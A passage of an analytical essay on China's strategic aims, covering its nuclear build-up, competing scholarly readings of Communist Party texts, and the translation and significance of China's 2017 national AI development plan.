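| US Department of Defense | Low 200s | Low 600s, through 2024 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
| SIPRI | 320 | 620, January 2026 | Continued growth over the coming decade |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | About 350 | About 600, July 2026 | More warheads in production |

The Pentagon's and SIPRI's estimates differ more for 2020 than for the latest year. By the Pentagon's estimates, China has tripled its arsenal since 2020, while by SIPRI's it has slightly less than doubled it. People who want to stress the speed of the build-up usually cite the tripling. China remains far behind the United States, which has about 3,700 usable warheads, and Russia, which has about 4,400.

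Growth has also slowed. The Pentagon's December 2025 report noted "a slower rate of production", which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) contrasted with an estimated 100 extra warheads a year since 2020. SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 warheads during 2025. The Pentagon still expects China to have 1,000 warheads by the end of 2030, which would require adding about 76 a year from January 2026. Korda (2026) says in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon has not repeated its 2022 projection of about 1,500 warheads by 2035.

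The supply of plutonium may limit how fast China can expand its arsenal. Korda says China cannot currently produce plutonium in large quantities and would probably need more to keep expanding. Two new reactors at Xiapu, on the south-east coast, could supply it, and satellite images suggest the first may already be running. Zhang thinks a shortage of material limits China less than many assume. He also says the new force draws on warhead designs China completed before it stopped testing in 1996. The test ban may therefore have held China back less than one would expect from the small number of tests it conducted.

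### Survival or a shield

For decades China's leaders thought a few warheads were enough. Mao told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. But a small arsenal deters an attack only if some of it would survive one. An enemy might try to destroy China's missiles on the ground, which strategists call a counterforce strike, and then shoot down the few that survived and were launched. A force that could absorb such a strike and still retaliate has a second-strike capability.

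A state may need many more missiles just to keep the deterrent it already has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China has 100 missiles able to reach the United States and that an American first strike would destroy 90 percent of them, leaving ten. If better American targeting raised that share to 97.5 percent, China would need 400 missiles to have ten left. If missile defences could also stop half of the survivors, China would need 800 for ten to get through. An outsider counting missiles would see an eightfold build-up, although China's aim had not changed.

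Zhang thinks this is roughly what happened. China built its force of the 1980s to hit Soviet cities, and once it could, it stopped making missiles and warhead material. It had almost no ability to hit back at the United States, which was then close to being an ally. Chinese leaders began to regard Washington as their main adversary after 2011, and during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016 they decided how large the new force should be. In Zhang's account, their main worry was that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could disarm China. Johnston had warned in 1998 that the Clinton administration's missile defence plans might lead China to modernise its nuclear forces, so this explanation is more than an excuse made up after the buildup.

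The other explanation is that China wants to be able to fight a conventional war without giving in to nuclear threats. If it attacked Taiwan, an American president might threaten to use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. That threat would be frightening while China's arsenal was vulnerable, but much less believable once China could be sure of retaliating. The outcome would then depend on ships, aircraft and conventional missiles close to China's coast, where China is strongest. Washington might also decide to stay out of the war, just as NATO has sent no troops to fight in Ukraine partly because of Russia's nuclear threats. Cheng cites the analyst Gerald Brown, who thinks China's new forces are meant to deter outside intervention and give China more freedom to act in the Taiwan Strait.

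A force that can survive a first strike would both protect China from nuclear coercion and shield an invasion of Taiwan. Beijing considers Taiwan its own territory, so it could honestly describe a shield for an invasion as protection against nuclear blackmail. Zhang's account is consistent with either motive, because the United States could have become the main adversary by threatening China or by standing between China and Taiwan. In the first case the build-up is a sign of fear, and in the second it supports an attempt to change the status quo. The timing doesn't clearly favour either explanation, since American weapons already threatened China's small arsenal well before 2011, at a time when China was adding little to it.

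China may also have other motives. David Logan and Phillip Saunders, two American specialists, think China mainly wants a secure second-strike force but might seek parity with the United States if it came to see a large arsenal as part of being a great power. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment sees a mixture of insecurity and ambition, in a system where loyalty to Xi has stifled debate about nuclear policy. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force, likewise finds both defensive and political motives. This mixed view is the most plausible, and it resembles Glaser's description of China as probably both insecure and greedy.

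Zhang expects the size of China's force to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons Washington builds. That makes his explanation partly testable. If the United States showed restraint and China kept building at the same pace, fear would explain the buildup less well. His explanation also implies that China would build more missiles if AI made its launchers and submarines easier to find.

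### Alert levels, missile types and the no-first-use pledge

The total number of warheads doesn't show which of the two purposes they serve, so the details of the force matter more. China has long kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may now have about 34 warheads deployed with operational forces, up from 24 a year earlier, compared with about 1,770 for the United States. They stress that the figure for China is very uncertain, partly because it relies on private remarks by American officials that Chinese submarines on patrol may be carrying nuclear-armed missiles.

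China does seem to want to be able to launch its missiles faster. The Pentagon says it is building an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would let it fire back before incoming warheads exploded. Its satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, and ground radars would then confirm the warning. This capability mostly fits a fear of losing the missiles on the ground, though it also creates a danger of launching on a false alarm. It would be more worrying if China began fitting warheads to large numbers of missiles outside a crisis, because that could mean it was preparing to start one.

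The roughly 320 silos that China has built since 2020 in three desert fields also suit a retaliatory force. An attacker would have to aim at all of them, including any that were empty. At two warheads each, a common planning assumption, that would take about 640 warheads, almost half of those the United States has deployed on ballistic missiles. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the silos. Korda's team has not found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm this, although the Pentagon may have other sources. The Pentagon also reports that corruption led to faulty lids on some silos.

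Submarines are harder to find than silos, so they suit retaliation even better. China has six that carry ballistic missiles. In July 2026 one of them fired what was probably a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, its first test at full range. From waters near China, the JL-2 can hit Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States. The Pentagon thinks China has replaced all its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3.

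Weapons for use within Asia are the strongest evidence for the shield explanation. The land-based DF-26, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and a new bomber-launched missile are both accurate enough for limited strikes. The Pentagon believes China is probably seeking warheads for such missiles with a yield below 10 kilotons, less than that of the Hiroshima bomb. Low-yield weapons add little to China's ability to destroy American cities, though they would be useful for threatening American bases and ships during a war over Taiwan. But China may also want them to deter similar American weapons, because the United States has had an 8-kiloton warhead on some of its submarines since 2019. Cheng thinks China is likely considering more of these weapons for both reasons.

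China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the pledge in November 2025. CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* says that India is the only other country with such a policy, and that India attaches conditions to it. The pledge alone would be weak evidence, but China keeps most of its warheads in storage, which makes it more believable. Cheng finds that China still appears to follow the pledge in both doctrine and operations, but she thinks its leaders would probably consider breaking it if they faced a threat to their existence. A failed invasion of Taiwan that endangered Party rule might be such a threat.

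Even a sincere pledge would offer Taiwan limited reassurance, because it does not restrict conventional war. China could invade the island without breaking the pledge and still rely on its nuclear forces to discourage the United States from using nuclear weapons in response.

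## What Communist Party texts say about China's aims

A government may build missiles and hold drills out of either fear or ambition, so many scholars also study what the Communist Party tells its own officials. Party leaders guide about 100 million members through regular speeches, reports and study guides, many of them public. Careful readers of these texts have reached opposite conclusions. Rush Doshi, an American political scientist who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, concludes that China has a long-running strategy to displace the United States. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan conclude that China is a status quo power concerned mostly with itself.

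### Which texts carry authority

At the Party congress, held every five years, the general secretary delivers a long report that CSIS calls arguably the most authoritative document in the Chinese system. It is more than Xi's personal view. The political scientist Holly Snape explains in ChinaTalk's *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* that Xi delivers it on behalf of the outgoing Central Committee, the few hundred senior officials who formally lead the Party between congresses. Howard Wang's RAND guide, *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), describes a drafting process that takes about a year and attracts several thousand suggested changes. The Central Committee's decisions and the five-year plans also come out of long negotiation, so they too show what the leaders could agree on.

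Newspaper commentary is harder to rank. The *People's Daily* often comments on foreign affairs under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like the Chinese for "voice of China" or "voice of the centre". Michael Swaine, who co-wrote RAND's 2000 study of China's "calculative" policy, at first classed these articles as quasi-authoritative. According to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), he later reclassified them as non-authoritative, though among the more prominent such sources. An article signed by a single scholar carries less weight than one a committee has approved.

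Leaders announce their decisions in set phrases called *tifa*, which officials must repeat word for word because new wording means a new policy. In 2013, for example, the leadership began calling the role of markets in allocating resources "decisive" instead of "fundamental". Most arguments over these phrases take place beforehand, in internal documents that the public does not see. In 1986 a group working on political reform spent two days debating what to call its proposal before settling on "building a socialist democracy". Once the leaders publish a *tifa*, officials show their loyalty by repeating it, and if some change it or leave it out, there may be a dispute at the top.

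Wang stresses that this coded language is not secret. Leaders use it to instruct the officials who carry out policy, so they cannot easily use it to fool foreigners without also confusing those officials. This is the best reason to take Party texts seriously. But a *tifa* records what the leaders agreed to say at the time, and their policy may turn out differently. The reformers of 1986 wanted to separate the Party from the government, but Xi has since done the reverse. Many foreign economists also think the state's role in the economy has grown since 2013.

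White papers have a more mixed audience. The State Council's information office has issued 173 of them since 1991, for readers in China and abroad, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*. In May 2025 it published the first one devoted to national security. At first it released only a short abstract in English, which suggests Chinese readers were the more important audience.

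### Doshi's three stages

For *The Long Game* (2021), Doshi collected a large digital archive of Party documents and looked for times when the leaders' strategic language changed and China's military, economic and diplomatic behaviour changed with it. He argues that Chinese strategy depends on how strong the leaders think the United States is, and that China becomes bolder when their estimate of American power falls. The leaders rarely discuss this openly. *Great Changes Unseen in a Century* (Doshi 2021), an excerpt from the book, describes their terms "multipolarity" and "the international balance of forces" as polite euphemisms for the relative power of China and the United States.

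| Stage | How the Party saw the United States | Guideline | What China tried to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 1989 | Powerful and newly threatening, after Tiananmen and the Soviet collapse | "Hide capabilities and bide time" | Quietly weaken American influence in Asia |
| From 2008 | Weakened by the financial crisis | "Actively accomplish something" | Build its own order in Asia |
| From 2017 | In such decline that its place as sole superpower was in doubt | "Great changes unseen in a century" | Expand worldwide and become the leading state by 2049 |

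This argument reverses Johnston's reading of China's membership of international institutions. Doshi thinks China joined Asian institutions in the 1990s partly to stop the United States from using them to set rules and build coalitions, and sought trade agreements to protect itself from American economic pressure. The claim that China was only biding its time had always been hard to test, but Doshi supports it with internal and semi-official texts that others can check.

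Doshi's dates are less certain. Chubb found that China's conduct at sea hardened in 2007, before the financial crisis. Scholars also disagree about what Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, did after the crisis. Doshi says Hu revised Deng's strategy. Daniel Tobin, an American specialist in Party ideology, says in The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping’s “New Era”* that Hu deliberately reaffirmed it in 2010 because he thought China was still too weak to lead. Tsang and Cheung say in *CLM Insights Interview with Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung* that Hu departed from Deng's approach but did not reverse it. These scholars disagree about Hu even though they all believe that China now has large ambitions. Their disagreement suggests that the second stage was less of a clean break than Doshi's scheme implies.

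The pattern is also weak evidence of China's goal. As Glaser argued, growing strength emboldens both frightened and greedy states, so China would have become bolder as American power seemed to fade whether it wanted to lead the world or only to secure Taiwan and its coast. Doshi's stages are good evidence that Chinese leaders respond to opportunity, but his claim that they want to take America's place depends on what the texts say about the final goal.

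### "Great changes unseen in a century"

The phrase adapts a lament from 1872, when Li Hongzhang, a Qing dynasty general, said that China faced great changes unseen in 3,000 years, meaning the intrusions of the Western powers. Yuan Peng, a researcher at a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security, was one of the first people to use the modern version, in a 2009 essay on the financial crisis and American economic dominance. A diplomat used it in a 2012 interview, but it then largely disappeared.

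The phrase came back in January 2017, a week before Trump's first inauguration. Yang Jiechi, then China's most senior diplomat, wrote that the world was seeing changes not encountered since the Cold War, "or even in a century", and mentioned the political situation in "some countries". Doshi takes this to mean Britain, which had voted to leave the European Union, and the United States. The following month Xi told a meeting on national security that the international balance of forces was changing profoundly. An official commentary for Party members said it was time to leave behind the era of hiding and biding. Late that year Xi used the full phrase at a conference of China's ambassadors, where earlier leaders had often announced changes in strategy.

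Wang describes much the same route for other *tifa*, some of which began in researchers' papers years before a leader adopted them. This route also explains the sudden jump Leonard found in the number of Chinese articles using the phrase. Doshi argues convincingly that the phrase is authoritative and expresses a belief that power is moving from the West to China. A 2019 white paper said outright that China's own rise was the greatest of the changes.

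But the phrase describes a trend, and leaders can welcome a trend without having planned it. Xi links it to a goal, "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", which China is supposed to complete by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Doshi therefore has to show that rejuvenation means displacing the United States. He quotes a senior academic who has advised the foreign ministry, Zhang Yunling, as expecting China to rank first in overall strength by 2050. Xinhua, the state news agency, predicted in an editorial that China would return "to the top of the world" by the same date. In an essay commissioned by the central government, a researcher at a state academy predicted that China's military spending might exceed America's by then.

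These texts are much more explicit than anything Doshi quotes from Xi, which weakens Doshi's case because the people who wrote them rank well below Xi. Doshi replies in effect that scholars and commentators can say openly what a leader has to hint at. That is sometimes true, but once Xi had endorsed the phrase, Chinese scholars also had good reason to compete to give it the grandest possible meaning.

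China could also aim to rank first without aiming to take over America's role. It has about four times as many people as the United States, so at half the American income per head its economy would be twice as large. Any Chinese government that wanted its people to live comfortably would be aiming for something like that. Xi's use of the phrase also reflects fear. In the speech that introduced it, he spoke of unprecedented challenges as well as unprecedented opportunities, and the 2019 white paper complained that a Cold War mentality of encirclement was returning.

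Doshi still held this view in his testimony to a House of Representatives committee, *Examining Policies to Counter China* (Doshi, 2025), which discussed how the United States should counter China's attempt to displace the American-led order.

### Counting words

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, drew on 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi. They concluded that China is a status quo power, more concerned with the stability of its regime than with the outside world. They describe China's aims as "unambiguous, enduring, and limited", and say these concern its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations. A summary from NCUSCR (2025), an American organisation that promotes ties with China, concludes that the United States does not need a hostile military posture in the Pacific, and that preparing to fight makes the two countries' other problems harder to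 solve.

The main danger in Doshi's method is selective quotation, and a large collection of texts guards against it. Thousands of speeches and essays will always include a few that sound like plans for world domination, and someone who reads only those few cannot tell whether they are typical.

The 12,000 articles in the collection are not independent pieces of evidence, though, because Party media repeat the leaders' phrases on purpose. Wang warns that a *tifa* gets its importance from its place in Party documents, not from how often it appears. It is also unsurprising that Chinese leaders talk mostly about China, since American presidents talked mostly about American jobs and prices while the United States was building a worldwide network of alliances.

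In the summer of 2026, *International Security*, which had published the study, printed four letters about it and a reply from Kang, Wong and Chan. The letters in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) came from Doshi; Jamie Gruffydd-Jones of the University of Kent; Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou of the Swedish Defence University; and Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall, who wrote jointly.

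Ghiselli and Hall objected that "focusing on frequency can miss crucial pieces of evidence". Their main example was the term "the United States", because Beijing usually attacks the United States without naming it. The 2025 white paper on national security, for example, accused "some countries" of launching tariff wars, trade wars, technology wars and public opinion wars against China. Informed readers know that this chiefly meant the United States, but a search for the country's name would miss the passage. The 2026 white paper on global governance also criticised the United States without naming it.

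The error could be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials refer to the United States 100 times in a year but name it only 20 times. A count of the name would miss 80 of those references. If relations then worsened and officials bluntly named the country in 60 of 100 references, the count would triple, although they were paying the United States no more attention than before. Officials do sometimes become blunter in this way. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries "led by the United States" of trying to contain China, and foreign journalists treated it as news because he so rarely named the country in such a charge.

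A researcher could reduce the problem by adding the euphemisms to the search, but "some countries" can also mean Japan or the Philippines. People who know the context would have to read at least a sample of the passages to decide which country each one was about.

The objection is right that counting mentions of the United States by name will understate how much Chinese officials think about it. But it doesn't show what they think, so it supports the hawks less than it might seem to. The passage about tariff and technology wars is a complaint about being under attack, and a full count of such passages might make China look more frightened but no more ambitious.

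The objection about China's conduct seems to be a stronger challenge to the study's conclusion. Ghiselli and Hall argued that even if China's goals have not changed, it now acts more often and accepts more risk as its power grows, and that the study seriously overlooked China's clashes with its neighbours. They added that a war over Taiwan would shatter the regional status quo. The study claims that China's aims are limited and that it is a status quo power, but a state can have limited aims and still be revisionist, as Schweller's jackals are. If China wants only to settle its borders on its own terms, and those terms include ruling Taiwan, its aims may be limited, but it is not a status quo power.

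### Fear for the regime

Scobell and He cite the 2025 study approvingly but rely less on counting. They start from the Party's fear that the United States wants to break up China and end Communist rule. The 2025 white paper places the Party's hold on power at the core of national security, ahead of defending the country's territory. In *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security* (2025), written for a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, Yohei Goto found both confidence and anxiety in the document.

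Fear of losing power could explain China's long-range plans for technology and military power, which hawks often cite as proof of a grand design. Scobell and He think China's leaders are quite confident that they will stay in power in the short term but worry much more about the medium and long term. A government with those worries would make long-range plans even if it had no wish to dominate anyone.

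They also suggest checking for propaganda by comparing what the Party tells foreigners with what it tells its own people, and they report that the two are broadly consistent about priorities. A 2024 survey by Tsinghua University found that 87.5 percent of Chinese respondents believed the United States wanted to contain China's development, and almost half thought it was trying to subvert the political system. Because the Party controls the news, this mainly shows that people have absorbed the official message, but it also means that the leaders are telling foreigners and their own public the same story about American hostility.

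Scobell and He are sceptical of the search for a Chinese grand strategy. They point out that Xi has never given a speech with that title and that scholars, not governments, write most of the work on the subject. They give good reason to be careful about piecing together a strategy from scattered quotations, but a government can pursue a strategy without calling it one.

Scobell and He also agree with the hawks more than their general argument suggests. If China took Taiwan, its armed forces would no longer have to prepare for the main war they now plan for, and its leaders could consider other goals. Scobell and He think China would most likely try harder to dominate the South and East China Seas. It might also try to make the western Pacific its sphere of influence, as far out as the island chain that includes the Marianas. The two consider this speculative, but if they are right, even people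 who read today's texts accurately might learn little from them about China's aims after such a victory.

### Readings that find larger aims

In *The CCP's Pursuit of Global Power* (Statecraft & Strategy, 2026), Jonah Reisboard and Peter Mattis argue that staying in power does not explain most of what the Party does. They say that most protests in China are small, concern issues such as housing, and are handled routinely by the police and censors. The protests against Covid lockdowns in November 2022, which spread to 39 cities, were an exception. The leaders therefore have time to pursue a positive programme of national greatness, and Reisboard and Mattis see no clear limit to what it might include.

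Reisboard and Mattis are right that the Party wants more than survival. But Scobell and He had already accepted that the leaders feel safe for now, and a lack of unrest today is little evidence of what they fear for the 2040s. Much of the programme that Reisboard and Mattis describe, such as building power stations and investing in robotics, would also suit a country with modest aims abroad. That they can see no limit to the Party's aims is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that no limit exists.

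Tobin makes a stronger case because he uses more authoritative texts. In his 2017 report to the Party Congress, Xi set the goal that by mid-century China should be a leading country in "comprehensive national power", a Chinese measure that combines military and economic strength with other factors such as diplomatic influence. The official English version says "a global leader". Chinese has no articles, so the original wording does not settle whether this means "a" or "the" global leader, though some foreign analysts have stressed the "a". Tobin argues that Beijing already considered China the world's second power in 2017, so it was unlikely to set a goal for 2049 that China had already reached.

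That inference is reasonable, though a government could also mean that it wants to close a large gap with the leading power. Tobin calls the translation a rare case in which the official English is more aggressive than the Chinese, which is evidence against the idea that officials use translations to hide China's ambitions from foreigners.

Tobin also takes Xi's Marxism seriously. In January 2013 Xi told senior officials that capitalism was bound to fail and socialism to win, but that this would take a long time, during which the two systems would both cooperate and compete. In 2021 the Central Committee declared that the contest had shifted significantly in socialism's favour. In February 2023 Xi again addressed senior officials, telling them that developing countries had noticed the contrast between a rising East and a declining West, and that China's path to modernity offered those countries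 a new choice.

The 2023 speech is especially useful because most of it was not public at first. Party media released it in pieces, and a fuller version appeared only in December 2024. Xi was speaking to provincial leaders and ministers, whom he had little need to reassure about China's peaceful intentions. He was harsher about the West than he usually is in front of foreigners, and described capitalism as inherently brutal. Yet he also said that China had never intended to export its model, and expected others to borrow from it because of its success. Tobin accepts that Xi expects the model to spread this way, and contrasts this with Stalin's practice of installing complete Communist dictatorships abroad.

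The texts support Tobin's claim that Xi wants China to lead the world and its system to win prestige at the West's expense. This counts against the view that China cares only about its borders. The aim is revisionist in Mastro's terms, but China could pursue it by growing richer and lending money, without the force that Schweller's definition requires.

In *China's Global Strategy under Xi Jinping* (2026), Tsang and Cheung say they believe Xi wants China to be pre-eminent but doesn't want it to replace the United States as global hegemon, because that role includes burdensome duties such as policing other people's conflicts. His model is an idealised version of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", in which other countries looked up to a superior China that seldom needed to use force. Tsang and Cheung point out that the real Chinese empires fought for their dominance, as other empires did.

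They also combine two explanations that other authors treat as rivals. In their account, the overriding aim is to keep Xi and the Party in power, and pre-eminence would serve that aim because nobody could then challenge the Party's system. If this is right, evidence that the Party is afraid doesn't show that its aims are small.

Their view of Taiwan is more worrying than the 2025 study's. They argue that Xi's predecessors saw the island as unfinished business from the civil war, with no meaningful deadline, whereas Xi has made it part of national rejuvenation and so given himself until 2050. Taking it would also humble the United States and demonstrate China's new position. They infer this deadline from two official statements, that rejuvenation requires unification and that China will achieve rejuvenation by mid-century. But both statements are authoritative, and Xi would find it embarrassing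 to abandon either.

### Would the texts differ if China sought hegemony?

In *Correspondence*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) welcomed the 2025 study by Kang, Wong and Chan as a challenge to conventional opinion, but said its data show "what China says it wants" and not what it wants. Kang, Wong and Chan had admitted that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric. They argued that the words still matter because they are what China wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones answered that the leaders may not believe them themselves.

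He is plainly right about statements aimed at foreigners. Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations in 1974 that if China ever became a superpower that bullied others, the world's peoples should help the Chinese people to overthrow it. Chinese leaders have promised ever since that China will never seek hegemony. They would promise this whether China's aims were limited or it meant to dominate Asia, so the promise is almost worthless as evidence. A leader could even make it sincerely while seeking pre-eminence, because the Chinese word for hegemony, *baquan*, suggests domination by bullying, and Xi may not think that this describes what he wants.

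Statements to a domestic audience deserve a little more weight, because a government that misleads its own people about its aims can leave them unprepared to carry them out. Hitler told a private meeting of German journalists in November 1938 that circumstances had forced him to talk of peace for years while Germany rearmed. He worried that Germans had come to believe it and would not be ready for war. A Chinese government that planned to conquer its neighbours would face the same difficulty if it spent decades telling its people and soldiers that it wanted only what was already China's.

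Concealing larger aims may cause fewer problems for China than it did for Hitler, because the Party has never published a full list of what "rejuvenation" includes. If a future leader decided that it required a Chinese sphere of influence in the western Pacific, he could say so without contradicting much that Xi has told the public. Any sensitive plan would be in the Party's classified documents, which foreign scholars cannot study.

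Still, a policy that millions of officials must carry out over several decades is hard to keep entirely out of the texts that instruct them. China's claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea appear constantly in these texts, and its leaders have repeated them so often to a nationalist public that backing down would be hard, so those aims are easy to believe. The speeches to senior officials that Tobin quotes show a wish for higher status and wider influence and a belief that the West is declining, but they don't add any territorial claims. This is moderate evidence that China's territorial aims are limited, and fairly strong evidence that its ambitions for international rank are not.

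Wang's method implies watching for changes in official wording, which should be more informative than the wording itself. But changes can also mislead. In 2020 and again in 2024, China's premier left out "peaceful" when he spoke of reunification with Taiwan in his annual report to the legislature. Foreign newspapers reported each omission as a possible warning. No attack followed, and in November 2026 Xi was again calling for peaceful unification.

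## The 2017 national AI plan

Foreign governments have drawn large conclusions about China's aims in AI from a few sentences in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council published on 20 July 2017. The plan set the goal of reaching a world-leading level by 2030. As a government document, it carries less weight than a report to a Party congress, but its drafters said they were following the Central Committee's requirements. Most English-speaking readers know it through DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy. The translation differs in several places from the Chinese text, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), and some of the differences affect how ambitious China seems.

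AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 helped prompt the plan. AlphaGo is a program built by Google DeepMind, and Lee was one of the world's best players of Go, an ancient Chinese game. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) puts the Chinese audience at more than 280 million. Two professors who advised on the plan called the match a "Sputnik moment", according to *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018).

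### Goals and targets

The plan has three stages, each with one target for the yearly output of the "core" AI industry and another for related industries. A trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion at the time.

| Year | Goal | Core industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
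| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading overall; become a main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Ding cites a market research firm that expected the core industry to produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. On that estimate, to meet the plan's targets the industry had to more than double every year for three years, growing tenfold, and then grow by only about 20 percent a year until 2030. Ding warns that the core industry is not clearly defined. The term seems to cover general-purpose work such as algorithms and chips, while smart cars and robots count as related industries.

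The plan gave several reasons for its goals. Other countries were treating AI as a matter of national strategy, China's growth was slowing, and its population was ageing. The plan also acknowledged that China lacked major original results, was well behind in core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

Most of the plan concerns factories, farms, hospitals and schools, but a good deal of it concerns control of the population. The plan says that AI could detect changes in "group cognition" and psychology early enough for the authorities to respond, and that it is irreplaceable for keeping society stable. It also calls for police equipment that combines video analysis with biometric identification. These passages fit Weiss and Wallace's account of a Party preoccupied with its own survival. They are evidence that the Party fears unrest at home, but they have little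 bearing on whether China wants to dominate its neighbours.

The plan promises "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, with security tests, certification and rules on liability. It names jobs as a near-term concern and social ethics as a long-term one. It also calls for international research on what DigiChina translates as "robot alienation". The Chinese word, *yihua*, is the Marxist term for things people have made coming to have power over them. The plan doesn't explain the phrase, but it may be an early reference to losing control of AI.

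The translation also obscures a reference to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The plan's long list of research topics includes *tongyong rengong zhineng*, now the usual Chinese term for AGI, which the translators rendered as "common AI". China was therefore interested in general AI by 2017, but one item among dozens does not show that it was racing to build it.

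The plan invited foreign companies to open research centres in China and proposed joint laboratories and new international AI organisations. It also encouraged Chinese firms to buy foreign ones and to take the lead in writing international technical standards.

### What a plan does in China

The State Council addressed the plan to every provincial government and ministry, but gave it no overall budget and left most of the details to others. A new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology was to coordinate the work and review progress every year. Companies were to choose their own technical approaches. Roberts and colleagues call the plan a "highly incentivised 'wish list'", because local officials and firms can see from it which projects Beijing will favour. Provincial leaders serve short terms and win promotion largely through economic results, so they have good reason to pursue those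 projects. The government also endorsed certain companies as "national champions", including Baidu for self-driving cars and Tencent for medical imaging. In return for working on the state's priorities, such firms get easier access to finance and government contracts.

This system can waste a lot of money. Local officials expect Beijing to rescue failed projects, and coastal provinces have built more ports than they needed, partly for prestige. The system can also make the plan look more powerful than it was. Roberts and colleagues cite a $5 billion AI fund in the city of Tianjin as a sign that local governments respond strongly to central policy, but Ding says Tianjin announced the fund a month before the plan came out. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, likewise point out that China's big technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the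 government set any targets.

Ministries competed over the plan too. An earlier AI policy had put four agencies in charge, but the 2017 plan gave the leading role to the science ministry alone. Five months later the industry ministry issued its own three-year action plan, and the number of offices involved eventually rose to 15.

Some analysts think "wish list" is too weak a term. OODA Loop's *China’s State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI*, a trade press article about a later AI policy, argues that such guidance works as a directive and that the Party expects everyone to comply. The two views are closer than they sound, because a governor or a company would be unwise to ignore the plan but could choose which of its many items to pursue. It is therefore risky to infer what Xi wants from any one item or any one company's project.

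### The goal of leading the world by 2030

DigiChina translates the 2030 goal as China becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". The Chinese word for "primary", *zhuyao*, can mean either "main" or "major". As with the "global leader" phrase in Xi's 2017 congress report, the original leaves open whether China would be the only such centre or one of several. The rest of the plan doesn't settle this, because it uses the same word both for a group, "the world's major developed countries", and for a single thing, the "main driving force" of industrial upgrading. 中国经贸聚焦's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), a magazine article, went further than DigiChina and called it the "premier" centre.

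The translators also left out *zongti*, meaning "overall". In the original, China's theories, technologies and applications should reach a world-leading level overall, which allows for falling behind in some areas. A summary on a legal website, China Justice Observer's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), keeps the qualification as "generally be world-leading".

In another passage, the translation makes China's rivals sound milder than the original does. The drafters wrote that the main developed countries were trying to secure *zhudaoquan*, a leading or dominant role, in technological competition, and that China must therefore grasp the strategic initiative. DigiChina translated both terms as "initiative", which removes the contrast between rivals who want to dominate and a China that wants room to act. The contrast is self-serving, but a worried government would describe its situation that way.

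All three choices make China look a little more ambitious or less defensive than the original does. The goal is still bold, because even in the most cautious translation China aims to reach the top rank in a technology its leaders consider vital.

A revisionist government could have written the 2017 plan. AI would strengthen both its economy and its armed forces, and the drafters tied the plan to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", which Doshi takes to include displacing the United States. A government worried about its security could also have written it. Such a government would list its rivals' plans and the chips it could not make, describe its security as increasingly complex, and conclude that it had to catch up before the gap became dangerous. The plan's opening pages come close to this. A government that mostly wanted growth would have written the long chapters on industry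 and public services.

Telling these governments apart requires knowing what China meant to do with its lead. Officials planning to use AI against the United States might discuss which American advantages to attack first or which technologies to deny to others. The plan contains nothing like this, but nobody would expect a government to publish such discussions on its website. The 2030 goal is therefore good evidence that China wants to be very strong in AI, but weak evidence of its reasons.

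### Military and civilian integration

Xi had made military and civilian integration a national strategy in 2015, and the 2017 plan applied it to AI. The plan called for universities, companies and arms manufacturers to keep in regular contact, share research facilities and transfer technology both ways between the civilian and military sectors. It also called for AI to support command decisions, defence equipment and wargaming (which DigiChina translates literally as "military deduction"), and for strong civilian researchers to take on major defence projects.

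A revisionist state preparing to seize territory would want this, and so would a state afraid that its enemy was about to pull ahead, because many of China's best AI engineers worked for private companies and the army would need their help. There is some evidence of that fear. In 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy to preserve the American military lead through new technology, and Ding reports that China's armed forces responded by investing more in AI. A government interested only in economic growth would have had much less use for the section, so it counts against reading the plan as purely economic.

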